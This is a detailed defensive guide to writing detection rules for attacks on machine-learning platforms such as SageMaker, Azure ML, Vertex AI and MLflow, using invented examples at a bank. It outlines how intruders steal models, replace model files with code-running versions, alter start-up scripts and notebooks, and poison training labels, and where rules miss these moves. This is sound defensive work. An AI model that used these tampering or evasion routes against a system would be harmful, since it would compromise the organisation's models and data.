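| A thief performs all four actions from one address | Alert | Alert |
| A thief changes address before the download | No alert | Alert |
| A thief finds the model through the registry's packages | No alert | Alert |
| A thief already knows where the file is | No alert | No alert |
| An employee looks up a model and downloads unrelated data | Alert, if all four events occur | No alert |
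| An employee looks up a model and downloads it to test it | Alert, if all four events occur | Alert |

### Azure Machine Learning

Azure logs the lookup and the download in separate tables, so any theft rule has to join them. Hawkins's query for model poisoning shows one way to do this, by searching for reads of a model's record, reads of a datastore's record, and both downloads (GetBlob) and uploads (PutBlob) in storage. Without the upload, the same pattern describes a theft, in which someone looks up a model, looks up the storage account that holds its files, and downloads files.

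His query joins the tables by subscription ID and resource group. A subscription is the account to which Azure bills resources, and a resource group is a set of related resources within it. Matching on these two fields is imprecise, because one resource group can contain a whole team's workspace and storage. A rule that requires only this match would treat the two events as the pattern if Lind opened a model's page while a training job was reading its data.

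The bank should therefore also require the same user in the workspace and storage entries, and check that the downloaded file belongs to the model. The file check needs a table of model locations, as on SageMaker. Where a datastore uses a shared key, the storage log has no user name to match, so the rule must rely on the file and the time. Microsoft's model table includes a correlation ID that groups related events. This helps an analyst collect the entries for one operation, but the bank should not assume that the storage log will contain the same ID.

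A rule for dataset theft has the same structure. It matches when one person reads a dataset's record, reads the record of the datastore behind it and then downloads the dataset's files. Training jobs can produce similar log entries every day, so the rule has to distinguish jobs from people.

Rules for detecting when someone looks up models and datasets, which Hawkins calls reconnaissance, can start from Microsoft's sample queries. The query for models doesn't sort its results and returns at most 100 rows, so in a busy workspace it may leave out the intruder's entries. Before using it, the bank should remove the limit, keep entries with a blank user name, and count how many different models each identity reads in an hour.

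For datasets, Microsoft's *Queries for the AmlDataSetEvent table* counts reads by user and dataset. The number of different datasets a user reads is a better measure for detecting theft than the number of reads. A user who reads 50 datasets once each in a day may be looking for something to take, but 50 reads of the same dataset are probably ordinary work.

New employees, auditors and inventory software also read many records in a short time, so an alert on lookups alone is weak evidence. The bank could store these alerts without sending them to an analyst, then raise the priority of any later theft alert from the same identity.

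### Vertex AI and BigML

In the theft that Hawkins and Thompson staged on Vertex AI, MLOKit takes the extra step of exporting the model to a Cloud Storage location that the stolen credentials can reach. It then downloads the files from there.

This step helps the defender, because the export request includes the destination. If the audit log keeps the request, a rule can take the location directly from the entry and doesn't need a separate table:

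```
for each export of a model:
    destination = the bucket and folder in the request
    if the bucket does not belong to the organisation:
        raise an alert
    else if anyone downloads a file from the destination
            in the next 24 hours:
        raise an alert
```

The rule treats other organisations' buckets separately because Google logs a download in the project that owns the bucket. If an intruder exports the fraud model to his own bucket, the bank's logs will contain the export but not the download. The rule also accepts a download by any identity, since the intruder may use one stolen login to export the model and another to download it.

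Some teams regularly export models, for example to run them on phones or on their own servers, and those exports will match this pattern. The bank can list those teams' usual destinations and exclude them. The rule will miss a thief who doesn't export anything. Many models on Vertex AI come from files that a team placed in a Cloud Storage bucket, and an intruder who can read that bucket can download the originals. For those models, the bank needs a join like the one for SageMaker.

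Hawkins and Thompson also used MLOKit to copy a dataset from BigML with an API key, the code that software uses in place of a password. If BigML's activity records identify both the key and the dataset, a rule can look for the use of one key to list the datasets and then download one. BigML's keys don't expire, so a thief who finds one in a public repository can wait for months between the two steps. Any download from an unfamiliar address should therefore trigger a separate alert.

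### MLflow

For MLflow, Hawkins gives text searches over the web server's access log instead of a full query. A request address containing /api/2.0/mlflow/model-versions/search indicates that someone is looking up models, and one containing /get-artifact indicates a download. A sequence rule could fire when one source address makes a search request and then a download request within 24 hours. Hawkins also gives a search for the word "mlokit", but it finds only people who use his tool without disguising it.

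Both searches also match ordinary work. Scripts that load the latest version of a model often search the registry first. MLflow's own web pages use /get-artifact to show files, so a data scientist who opens a chart from a training run will match the theft search. The response size, which gunicorn's standard log format includes, can help distinguish charts from models, because a chart might be 200 kilobytes and a model several gigabytes. A minimum size of, say, 50 megabytes would exclude most charts but also miss the theft of a small model.

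The searches also miss some activity. MLflow's web pages send registry requests to addresses that begin with /ajax-api/ instead of /api/, so the lookup search misses an intruder who uses a web browser. On servers that pass artifacts through to users, MLflow's Python software downloads them from addresses that contain /mlflow-artifacts/ instead of /get-artifact. A defender should look up and download a test model from both the browser and Python, then write the searches to match every address these actions leave in the log.

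If the access log has no user names, a lookup by one employee and a download by another behind the same company gateway will also look like the work of one person.

### A rule for copied training data

A rule for data extraction can't just flag anyone who reads a whole dataset, because training jobs do that all the time. A thief who copies the bank's 50,000 payment files once adds only 5% to the log entries that its jobs create every day.

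The rule becomes practical once the bank separates reads by training jobs from reads by people. This requires giving jobs their own execution role, which notebooks must not share. The bank can then apply different tests to each:

```
for each successful read of a file in the training dataset:
    if the identity is the training role:
        if the source is outside the bank's cloud network:
            raise an alert
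        if no job that uses this dataset is running:
            raise an alert
    otherwise:
        if the source is outside all the bank's networks:
            raise an alert
        if this identity has read more than 5,000
                different files in 24 hours:
            raise an alert
```

The figure of 5,000 is a tenth of the dataset. It's a placeholder, and the bank should set it after measuring how much its staff normally read. Here is the result for one invented day:

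| Identity | Source | Different files read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training role, during 20 scheduled jobs | Cloud network | 50,000 | No alert |
| s.lind | Office | 40 | No alert |
| A second data scientist | Office | 31,000 | Alert: more than 5,000 files |
| d.moreau | 203.0.113.40 | 12 | Alert: outside address |
| Training role | 203.0.113.40 | 3 | Alert: training role outside the cloud network |

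The last row is the strongest evidence of an attack. Training jobs run on cloud machines, so requests using their role should not come from an outside address. If they do, someone has probably copied the role's credentials from a notebook or a training machine. The second data scientist may have a good reason for downloading 31,000 files, and an analyst can ask them what it was.

The rule can check whether a job is running by using CreateTrainingJob entries, which include the role and the location of the input data, along with SageMaker's record of when each job ended. The bank needs a list of the addresses its jobs use so that the rule can recognise the cloud network. If the jobs reach S3 through a private connection, each log entry also includes that connection's ID, which is easier to match than a list of addresses.

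Counting files doesn't work if the dataset is one large file, so the rule should then add up the bytes sent, where the log entries include them. A 24-hour count also misses slow theft. An intruder inside the bank's network who copied 4,500 files a day would have the whole dataset on the twelfth day without triggering an alert. A second count over a month would catch this.

An execution role may have read access to much more than one dataset. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* shows an execution role that can list every S3 bucket in the account and read and write files in other teams' buckets. In some configurations, these buckets include the one that holds the CloudTrail logs, so an intruder could delete the evidence the rule depends on. The bank should limit each role to the buckets it needs and keep its logs in a separate account.

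An intruder can also copy the data through a training job, by starting one with the usual role and dataset but supplying code that sends the data elsewhere. All the reads come from the right role, inside the cloud network and during a running job, so the dataset rule doesn't fire. The log entry for the job's start offers another chance to catch him. *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* (2026), from the security company Elastic, describes a rule that fires when an account assigns a SageMaker job or notebook an execution role that the account has not used in the previous seven days.

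The Elastic rule would catch a thief who used Moreau's login to start a training job if her work never involves starting them, but not if she starts jobs with that role every week. It would also fire when a colleague who normally starts training jobs comes back from a two-week holiday and starts one.

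## Matching changes to training data, models and pipelines

A thief only has to read files, but an intruder who poisons a model has to change the stored model, the code and settings that run training, or the training data. Each of these changes leaves its own log entry.

| What changes | What the log records | What the log leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A stored model file | A write to the model's location | How the new model behaves |
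| Training code or settings | A new start-up script, a push to the code repository or a write to a notebook file | Usually, what the code does |
| A dataset | New, overwritten or deleted files | Whether the new records are true |

At the bank, nobody has a reason to change the fraud model's file once training ends. But data scientists edit the training code every day, and new payments enter the dataset every night. A rule that detects a replaced model file can therefore be short and fairly precise, while rules for code and data changes need more context.

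### Replaced model files on SageMaker

Hawkins's SageMaker rule for model poisoning adds **PutObject**, an upload to S3, to the four events in his theft rule. It keeps the 24-hour window and the match on identity and address. He staged an attack by downloading a model, altering a file inside it and uploading the result to the original's location. His query found the account he had used.

Hawkins wanted control of the machine that loads the model, and he got it when the altered model was next deployed. This works because loading some model formats can run code stored in the file. Pickle saves a Python object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and the program that loads the file carries them out, even if they call functions unrelated to the model. Other formats let developers store custom parts of a model as code. *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), by security researchers at the software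 company JFrog, reports that most formats in use can run code on loading, and demonstrates it with a file from Keras, a library for building neural networks. Formats that hold only numbers and descriptions don't have this problem. Code in a tampered file has the same access as the program that loads it, which at an endpoint can include live transactions and cloud credentials.

Adding PutObject to the theft rule doesn't narrow it much, because any upload counts. If Lind, the data scientist who set off the theft rule by accident, also saves a chart to S3 that afternoon, she meets the condition for model poisoning without having touched a model.

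The rule also misses some real attacks:

- **Slow attacks.** An intruder may download the model on Monday, spend a few days altering it and upload it on Friday. No 24-hour window contains both steps.
- **Uploads in parts.** AWS's command-line tool splits files larger than 8 megabytes by default. CloudTrail logs these uploads as CreateMultipartUpload, UploadPart and CompleteMultipartUpload instead of PutObject. Many models are larger than 8 megabytes.
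- **Copies within S3.** An intruder can upload the altered file to another bucket and copy it over the original, which S3 logs as CopyObject.

A better rule starts from the write itself. It uses the table of model locations that the bank built to detect theft:

```
for each successful upload or copy to a model's location:
    if the identity is the training role
            and the file did not exist before:
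        do nothing
    otherwise:
        raise an alert with the model, the writer
        and any endpoint that has loaded the model since
```

SageMaker normally saves each training job's output in a new folder, so even the training role has little reason to overwrite a finished model. A rule that alerts on these overwrites doesn't need lookup events or a 24-hour window, so it can catch an intruder who looks up a model and waits more than a day to overwrite it.

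The identity in the alert may be a notebook's execution role, not a person. SentinelOne reports that AWS has narrowed the default permissions for new roles, but older roles keep their access to every bucket unless someone changes them. An old role from a marketing project could therefore overwrite the fraud model. The bank should remove that access as well as write the rule.

The uploaded file takes effect only when SageMaker next fetches it, for example when someone redeploys the model or the endpoint adds a machine. Until then, the endpoint uses the version it has already loaded, so an analyst who responds quickly may have time to restore the original. If the bucket keeps old versions, the bank can also compare the two files to see what the intruder changed.

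An intruder who can write to the model registry can upload a tampered file elsewhere and register it as version 8 of the fraud model, without overwriting anything. The registration leaves a CreateModelPackage log entry. The bank should check whether the new version's file came from one of its training jobs, and whether the account that registered it normally publishes models.

### Replaced model files on Azure

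Hawkins's Azure rule for model poisoning matches reads of a model and a datastore with a download (GetBlob) and an upload (PutBlob) in the same subscription and resource group. It lists the user account, the replaced files, and the model and datastore they belong to. The Azure theft rule builds on this rule.

Two people in the bank's fraud team could satisfy this join without either doing anything unusual. In the following invented example, everything happens on one morning in the same resource group. Okafor, a colleague, writes the team's reports.

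| Time | User | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | s.lind | Read model | fraud-v7 |
| 10:03 | s.lind | Read datastore | fraud-models |
| 10:20 | t.okafor | GetBlob | reports/april.xlsx |
| 10:41 | t.okafor | PutBlob | reports/may.xlsx |

Lind looked up a model and Okafor updated a spreadsheet. All four operations share a subscription and a resource group, so the join treats them as one attack.

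Matching on identity clears them both, because Lind wrote nothing and Okafor looked up no model. Identity isn't enough by itself, though. If Lind had looked up the model and then updated the spreadsheet herself, one person would have performed all four operations. The rule should also check that the uploaded file is at the model's location:

```
for each read of a model's record:
    for each successful upload in the next 24 hours:
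        if the user is the same
                and the file is at that model's location:
            raise an alert
```

The table shows how each condition affects the result.

| What happens | Resource group only | With identity | With identity and file path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind looks up a model and Okafor updates a spreadsheet | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Lind looks up a model and updates a spreadsheet | Alert | Alert | No alert |
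| An intruder replaces the model with Moreau's login | Alert | Alert | Alert |
| An intruder looks up the model with Moreau's login, then replaces it with a storage key | Alert | No alert | No alert |

The tighter match misses the last row, because a request that uses the storage account's key has no user name to match against Moreau's lookup. The bank can cover this case with a second rule, like the one for SageMaker, that alerts on any write to a finished model's location, regardless of who looked it up. Microsoft notes that StorageBlobLogs has fields for the type of authentication and the software that made the request. If the bank's training jobs never use the key, a write with the key is suspicious even before the analyst knows who made it.

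Azure splits large uploads too. They appear as PutBlock and PutBlockList, so both rules should look for those operations as well as PutBlob.

### Start-up scripts on SageMaker notebooks

SageMaker can run a script, which AWS calls a **lifecycle configuration**, whenever a notebook's machine starts. Administrators use the script to install software. It runs as root, the account with full control of the machine.

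Hawkins's rule for malicious start-up scripts looks for five events from one identity and address within 24 hours:

- **ListNotebookInstances** finds the notebooks.
- **StopNotebookInstance** stops one, since SageMaker doesn't allow changes to a running notebook.
- **CreateNotebookInstanceLifecycleConfig** saves the script.
- **UpdateNotebookInstance** attaches the script to the notebook.
- **StartNotebookInstance** starts the notebook again, which runs the script.

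Hawkins needed full access to SageMaker for this attack, far more than he needed to steal or replace a model. Few accounts at the bank should have that much access, so fewer people can trigger the rule by accident. Those who can are mostly administrators, and installing a new library this way involves the same five actions as the attack.

An intruder can avoid the last step, starting the notebook, by attaching the script to one that is already stopped and waiting for its owner to start it. Hawkins recommends shutting down and starting cloud machines on an automatic schedule to limit how long an intruder can use them. That schedule could also stop and start the notebook for the intruder, so the rule wouldn't find all five events under his identity.

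He could also edit a script that notebooks already use. This takes a single request, UpdateNotebookInstanceLifecycleConfig, which isn't among the five events. Every notebook with that configuration will run the new script when it next starts.

Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Notebook Lifecycle Configuration With Suspicious Script Content* (2026) covers both the creation and editing of lifecycle configurations. CloudTrail logs the script in encoded form with either request. The rule decodes it and searches for text typical of malicious scripts, such as commands that give an outsider control of the machine, fetch its cloud credentials, or download a file and run it immediately. Unusually, the defender can read the attacker's code in the log instead of inferring its purpose from the surrounding events.

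Elastic states in the rule's notes that the text search can flag ordinary setup scripts, which also download software, and will miss commands that an intruder has disguised. Elastic therefore pairs it with a broader rule that alerts on any change to a lifecycle configuration. At a bank where administrators change these scripts twice a month, an analyst could read every change. A company with hundreds of changes would probably use the broader rule as a record and investigate only the scripts that match the text search.

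The query appears to extract only one script per request, but a request can contain two: one that runs when SageMaker creates the notebook and one that runs at every start. A defender should test the rule with a harmless matching script in each position.

SageMaker Studio uses different events. Creating a start-up script there produces a CreateStudioLifecycleConfig event, which neither Hawkins's rule nor Elastic's includes. If the bank's data scientists work in Studio, the bank needs a separate rule for that event and for the requests that attach the script to a user or domain.

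When either rule fires, the bank first needs to check whether any notebook has started since the change. If none has, the bank can remove the script before it runs. If one has, Elastic advises stopping the notebook and replacing its role's credentials, then reviewing what the role has done since.

### A changed file in the code repository

In another of Hawkins's scenarios, the intruder attacks without logging in to the training platform. On a company file share, he finds an access token for Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing and building code. He uses it to change an MLflow project file, which tells the software how to run the training code. The company's automation fetches the updated code and runs it on SageMaker, which gives the intruder control of the machine.

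Hawkins published no rule for this attack, which is harder to detect than the others because the intruder's identity appears only in the repository's log. SageMaker's log contains a normal job that the automation started with its usual role, so Elastic's rule for unfamiliar execution roles won't fire. Any rule that groups events by identity will treat the repository events and the SageMaker job as unrelated.

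The halves share a **commit**, a saved set of changes with its own ID. If each job's log entry includes the ID of the commit it runs, a rule can trace the job to the person who changed the code. MLflow can record the commit automatically when a run starts from a Git repository (Git is the usual software for tracking code). On SageMaker, the automation can tag each job with the ID, and the bank should then check that the tag appears in CloudTrail. Azure's log of experiment runs has an identity column, according to Microsoft. If an entry there has no commit ID, the automation can write a separate log line with the job and the commit.

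The bank also needs a record of each push, which is the upload of new commits to the repository. Some services leave pushes out of their audit logs, but the bank can have the service notify the SIEM after each one. The rule should use the login that made the push, not the author's name in the Git commit, because whoever creates the commit can type any name there.

The obvious rule would look for a suspicious push and then wait for a job that runs the same commit. It would fail in this invented example:

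| Time | Log | Identity | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May, 18:00 | SageMaker | Automation role | Job runs commit A |
| 19 May, 23:52 | Repository | d.moreau, from 203.0.113.40 | Push of commit B, which changes the project file, with no review |
| 20 May, 08:30 | Repository | s.lind, from the office | Push of commit C, which corrects a comment, after a colleague's review |
| 20 May, 09:00 | SageMaker | Automation role | Job runs commit C |

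No job ever runs commit B by itself. Commit C includes it, however, so the 09:00 job runs the intruder's change under Lind's commit. The rule therefore has to examine everything that changed since the previous job:

```
for each training job:
    previous = the commit that the last job ran
    current = the commit that this job runs
    for each push after previous, up to and including current:
        if the push changed code or settings that the job uses
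                and (nobody else reviewed the push
                     or the login has not used this address before):
            raise one alert with the push, the changed files
            and the job
```

In the example, the rule compares commit A with commit C and finds two pushes. Moreau's push changed the project file without a review, so the rule raises an alert. Lind's push passes because a colleague reviewed it and she made it from the office.

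The rule moves forward to the next commit after each job, so it reports a suspicious change once, at the first job that includes the change. The bank should run the rule separately for each training pipeline, since two pipelines may use the same repository on different schedules.

The number of false alarms depends largely on how the bank reviews code changes. If every change to the training code needs a second person's approval, an unreviewed push is rare and worth a phone call. If data scientists push directly several times a day, the review condition will match nearly every push, and the bank will have to rely on the source address. An intruder with two stolen logins can also avoid the review condition by using one to approve a change made with the other.

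The alert arrives only after the malicious code has started to run. Alerting at the push would give earlier warning but produce more unnecessary alerts, because many changes never reach a training machine. For its most valuable models, the bank can make the automation wait for approval whenever a push meets the rule's conditions, so that an analyst sees the change before the job starts.

Hawkins notes that staff sometimes fetch new code and run it by hand. Doing this in a notebook may leave no job entry or commit ID. The bank can't apply the rule there, but it can still watch for an intruder's next steps, such as using the notebook role's credentials from an outside address.

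### Notebooks changed through their storage account

An Azure Machine Learning workspace keeps its notebooks in a **file share**, a set of folders in the storage account behind the workspace. *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, by the security testing company NetSPI, found that anyone who can read and write to that account can change the notebooks, even without permissions in the workspace itself. If a changed notebook runs on a schedule or as part of a pipeline, the new code runs without anyone opening the notebook.

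NetSPI also reported a flaw that let people with read-only access to a workspace obtain the storage account's keys. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but the route through the storage account still works because it relies on how the service stores notebooks.

This attack appears in the storage account's log, not the workspace log, as a write to a file ending in .ipynb, the extension for Jupyter notebooks. Azure logs file shares in **StorageFileLogs**, separately from the blob storage that holds models and datasets. A bank that has turned on logging for blobs may therefore have no record of writes to its notebooks until it adds a diagnostic setting for file shares.

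NetSPI recommends a second source, the Azure Activity Log, which records management events. An intruder usually has to request the storage account's keys before editing a notebook, and this request appears in the log as "List Storage Account Keys". An analyst can find the changed notebook in the storage log and the login used to request the keys in the Activity Log.

Neither event is rare. Administrators' tools list keys for legitimate reasons, and data scientists save notebooks all day, which also writes to the share. A rule can combine them:

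```
for each request for the storage account's keys:
    for each write to a notebook file in that account
            in the next 24 hours:
        if the write did not come from a workspace machine:
            raise an alert with the login that requested
            the keys and the notebook that changed
```

Before using the rule, the bank should save a notebook in the normal way and note which address and authentication type the log records, so that it can exclude ordinary saves. The rule misses intruders who already have the key, for example from an old script, or whose own login has direct access to the files. For notebooks that run on a schedule, the bank could alert on every write from outside the workspace, with or without a request for keys.

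An analyst who opens the notebook may not notice the change at once, because an attacker can collapse the added cell's code and output, as NetSPI did. The added code can also act under the identity of whoever runs the notebook, so an analyst reading later log entries may mistake an innocent data scientist for the intruder. The time of the file write helps distinguish the data scientist's own actions from those of the added code.

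### Changes to training data

Hawkins and Thompson describe two ways to poison data. An attacker can modify the training dataset directly or get their own records into the raw data the organisation builds it from.

Hawkins's Azure repository includes a rule for dataset poisoning. Such a rule can follow the same pattern as the one for models, with AmlDataSetEvent in place of AmlModelsEvent. It would match when someone reads a dataset's record and its datastore's record, then downloads and uploads files in the same storage account. As in the rule for models, the bank should correct the join by matching the user and checking that the uploaded file belongs to the dataset.

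A rule like this detects only that someone changed the data, however precise the match is, because the log doesn't contain the records themselves. If Lind corrects 400 wrong labels, or an intruder changes 400 fraudulent payments to "honest", the log may show one upload of one file in either case. Almost any change to a finished model is suspicious, whereas datasets are supposed to change.

Commercial alerts reflect this uncertainty. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI dataset modification* alert has a severity of "Low", which drops to "Informational" when the change comes from an internal address. The company's *Suspicious AI Dataset Label Modification* alert covers label changes by an identity that doesn't typically work with labels. It is also rated "Low", although changed labels are what an attacker targeting the bank's fraud model would want.

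Three details in the log can narrow the search. Suppose the bank's ingestion job runs at 01:00 every night and adds the previous day's payments as a new file.

**The account or role that wrote the data** is the most useful detail to check. If only the ingestion job's role should add payments, a write by Moreau's account needs an explanation. As with training jobs, this check works only if notebooks don't share the job's role.

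**The time of a write** can help reveal an attack when the write comes from the expected role. If the ingestion role writes at 15:20, when no job is running, someone may have stolen its credentials. The rule should compare the write with the job's actual start and end times rather than the schedule, because a job that fails at 01:00 may run again at 09:00.

The bank can tell changed records from new ones by checking whether a write **overwrites** an existing file. Storage services generally replace a whole file even when someone edits a single line, so a corrected label appears as a write to an existing file name, while new payments arrive under a new name. The upload entry may look the same in either case, so the bank needs a list of existing files to compare it with. Deleting examples of one type of fraud can also make a model worse at finding it, and deletions have their own events, such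 as DeleteObject on S3.

Together, they make a short rule:

```
for each successful write or deletion in the training dataset:
    if the writer is not the ingestion role:
        raise an alert
    else if no ingestion job is running:
        raise an alert
    else if the event overwrites or deletes an existing file:
        raise an alert
```

The last condition could cause false alarms at a real bank. Customers often report fraud weeks after a payment, so the bank has to change labels from "honest" to "fraud". If the ingestion job does this by rewriting old files, the rule will fire almost every night. The bank can avoid this by keeping late corrections in separate files and combining them with the payments at training time, so that an overwritten payment file is unusual again.

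On Azure, labels may also have their own log. Microsoft's *AmlDataLabelEvent* describes a table for access to data labels and labelling projects, with columns for the project, the datastore and the names of the label classes. An analyst can use it to find the project where someone worked on labels. It is less useful if the bank's labels are a column in its payment files, because a change to a label then appears only as a write to storage.

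After an alert, an analyst has to compare the old file with the new one, and can start by counting the changed labels. If 412 payments went from "fraud" to "honest" and all of them were to the same merchant, the analyst has evidence that no storage log could provide. The comparison requires the old file, so the dataset's bucket should keep previous versions. The analyst also needs a list of the training jobs that read the new file, because restoring the data doesn't repair a model already trained on the changed version.

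The bank may not have much time to respond. JFrog describes pipelines that automatically train a new model when a dataset changes, evaluate it and deploy it if it passes. On such a pipeline, one altered file can affect live payments without further action by the intruder. The evaluation may miss the problem, because a model that lets one merchant's fraud through can still score well on other merchants' fraud. The bank could pause automatic deployment while a dataset alert is open.

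A dataset can occasionally also contain code. In 2024, JFrog found that a popular library for loading datasets from the Hugging Face website by default ran a script stored alongside the data. Later releases dropped this feature, and JFrog found no other library that had it. Still, a dataset of payments shouldn't contain scripts, so the bank can alert on any program file that appears in it.

The rule can't detect the second of Hawkins and Thompson's routes, in which the attacker gets his records into the raw data. If a fraudster makes hundreds of small payments that customers never dispute, the bank's own process will label them "honest". The ingestion job then adds them at 01:00, under the right role and in a new file, so every field in the log is normal.

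## Comparing activity with a baseline, and the cost of false alarms

A thief who already knows where the bank keeps a model can download it without looking anything up, so a sequence rule has nothing to match. He can also use a tool that no researcher has studied. It's harder for him to imitate the person whose login he stole, because he may not know her habits. Moreau works on card fraud, from the office, and downloads a few gigabytes a day. A thief using her login to collect the bank's models will probably open a model she has never opened, connect from a new place, or copy far more than she does.

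Baseline rules compare activity with established habits. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), calls this anomaly detection and says it could catch attacks that are new to the defender, as well as abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to write into a policy. A theft with a valid login can be both. But honest people also trigger alerts when they do something new.

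### When suspicious behaviour is normal

A baseline rule works only if attacks look unusual, and on machine-learning systems they may not. Sharma and Sedai (2026), in *Breached in 86 seconds*, make this argument from records of Azure Kubernetes Service, where companies run software in isolated packages called containers. Both are security researchers at Microsoft, and they presented the work in March 2026 at a forum of its Defender Experts team. They describe several habits that would raise alarms in most other systems:

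- Containers install new software while they are running, thousands of times a day across production clusters.
- Containers request cloud credentials from a service on their own machine. An attacker's request goes to the same address with the same headers.
- Machines with graphics processors run containers with privileged access because the work requires it, so an intruder in the container often controls the machine too.

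Security teams have learned to ignore package installations. In the breach that Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived, and each step resembled routine work. They conclude that the weakness lies in what defenders treat as a signal rather than in their tools.

Their post gives no sample size or false-alarm rate, and Microsoft sells monitoring for these systems. It also concerns containers, whose logs differ from those of a model registry. Still, similar patterns occur at the bank, where training jobs read 50,000 files at a time and scripts list the registry before they load a model. Either would be worth a follow-up call if it came from the payroll department. A single baseline for the whole fraud team would treat both as normal for everyone, including Moreau, who has never done either by hand. The bank should therefore keep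 a separate baseline for each identity and avoid grouping training roles with people.

Sharma and Sedai also report that 51% of the workload identities (accounts used by software) that Microsoft observed were completely inactive. An idle account has a simple baseline because any activity departs from it. If an account has been idle for 90 days, the bank could alert on its next request or delete the account.

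The bank can also reduce false alarms by installing software when it builds a container, so that an installation in a running container becomes rare enough to alert on.

### First-seen pairs

The simplest baseline rule fires when an identity uses something for the first time within a look-back period. For model theft, the pair to check is the user and the model:

```
for each successful download of a model file:
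    if this identity has not downloaded any version
            of this model in the last 90 days:
        raise an alert
```

If a thief uses Moreau's login to download the credit-scoring model, the rule fires on the first file, regardless of its size or how the thief found it. The rule doesn't fire if the thief downloads the fraud model, because Moreau downloads that one every week.

The rule compares models rather than versions because if it treated fraud-v8 as a new object, the whole team would set it off on the day of the release. It can look up each file's model name in the table of model locations from the theft rule.

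The look-back period has a large effect on false alarms. Lind tests the credit model at the end of each month. With a seven-day look-back, the rule flags her every month, while with 90 days it flags her once. Elastic's *New terms rules*, the documentation for rules of this type, warns that windows of one to seven days may produce more false positives from infrequent but known combinations. With a 90-day window, however, Moreau's login can fetch a model without an alert for up to 90 days after she leaves the project. The bank also needs 90 days of data events in its SIEM before the rule works properly.

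For example, Elastic's published rule *AWS API Activity from Uncommon S3 Client by Rare User* (2026) looks for requests from S3 Browser and Cyberduck, two desktop programs for browsing and copying files in S3. Both have legitimate uses, but attackers have also used them to steal data. CloudTrail records each request's **user agent**, the text in which the requesting software identifies itself, and the rule searches it for the two names.

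| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Requests it considers | Successful ones from S3 Browser or Cyberduck |
| Pair it checks | `cloud.account.id` and `user.name` |
| Look-back period | 7 days |
| How often it runs | Every 5 minutes |
| Severity | Low |

The account ID here identifies the bank's AWS account, so the rule fires when a user in that account makes a request with either program for the first time in a week. If Moreau has never used Cyberduck and someone uses it with her login at 02:17, an analyst gets an alert. A colleague who uses Cyberduck every other week sets off the rule each time. If another colleague uses it every day, the rule fires only the first time, so a thief could then use Cyberduck with that colleague's login without setting off the rule.

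The pair doesn't include a model or a bucket, so the alert is the same whether the user fetched the fraud model or a chart. A thief who uses AWS's own command-line tool or changes the user agent doesn't trigger the rule. Elastic lists data migration, backups, developer testing and other software built on Cyberduck's libraries as harmless causes of alerts. The bank could make the rule more relevant by limiting it to the buckets that hold models and training data.

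The query in Elastic's rule for unfamiliar SageMaker execution roles treats the role behind a session as the user's identity, so people who share a role also share a baseline. Once one of them has started a training job with a given execution role, anyone else working under the shared role, including an intruder, can do the same for the next week without triggering an alert.

### Rarity among peers

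Elastic wrote the names of the two programs into its S3 rule's query because it judged in advance that few companies use them. Despite its name, the rule doesn't calculate how uncommon a program is, so it still treats Cyberduck as uncommon even if half of the bank's data scientists use it.

A rule that measures rarity needs a peer group, such as the other members of Moreau's team:

share = peers who downloaded the model in the last 90 days / all peers

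The bank might alert when someone downloads a model for the first time and fewer than 10% of their peers have used it. Here is the result for Moreau, who has nine peers in this invented example:

| Model | Has Moreau used it? | Peers who have | First-seen rule | With the peer condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Yes | 8 of 9 | No alert | No alert |
| Merchant risk | No | 6 of 9 | Alert | No alert |
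| Treasury pricing | No | 0 of 9 | Alert | Alert |

Most of her team works with the merchant-risk model, so her first download of it is probably the start of a new task. The peer condition removes that false alarm, but it would also remove a true one if a thief used her login to take the model.

Microsoft Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, builds peer groups automatically. According to Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, Sentinel ranks each user's top 20 peers by their shared security groups, mailing lists and other associations. Small groups count for more than large ones, which makes sense because a mailing list for the whole bank reveals little about a person's work. Microsoft lists a period of 180 days for checking whether a user is performing an action for the first time or whether the action is uncommon among peers, and 10 days for checking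 whether it is uncommon for the user.

The bank should check a few of these groups by hand. A staff directory may place a data scientist with her department when she actually works on another department's project. A contractor may belong to too few groups for a useful comparison.

A rule can also measure rarity within one account. Elastic's *AWS Rare Source AS Organization Activity* does this for identities that normally connect from trusted cloud networks. It requires at least 100 events from those networks, no more than 1% of activity from an unusual network, and at least two kinds of suspicious action from that unusual network. This suits a training role, whose requests should nearly all come from the cloud. But a thief who copies 50,000 files from his own network could push its share above 1%, and the rule would no longer match. The bank would need a volume rule to catch him.

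### Unusual volume

A volume rule compares how much someone downloads today with how much they usually download. Over seven working days, Moreau downloaded 2, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 3 gigabytes. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the days: 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5. The middle value, or **median**, is 3.
2. Find each day's distance from the median. In the original order, these are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 2 and 0.
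3. Sort the distances: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2. The middle one is 1. This is the **median absolute deviation**, which measures how much her days usually vary.

The score for a new day is then:

score = (today's volume − median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The constant 1.4826 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. A day of 40 gigabytes scores (40 − 3) / 1.4826, or about 25. If the bank chooses a cut-off of 3.5, the rule flags any day above 8.2 gigabytes, including this one.

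The theft of a single model may not raise the score above the cut-off. If a thief downloads one 4-gigabyte model on a day when Moreau downloads nothing, the score is (4 − 3) / 1.4826, or 0.7. If she also downloads her usual 3 gigabytes, the total of 7 gigabytes scores 2.7, still below the cut-off. A first-seen rule could catch either theft if Moreau hadn't used the model recently.

A past theft distorts the median less than the average. Suppose Moreau's 40-gigabyte day enters the history and a second one follows. The median and the median absolute deviation haven't changed, so the second day also scores 25. The first theft would inflate an average and a standard deviation, so the second would score only about 2.5.

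Some people download nothing on most days, so their median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. The bank can set a minimum deviation, say 1 gigabyte. If such a person then downloaded 6 gigabytes, they would score 4.0 and set off the rule.

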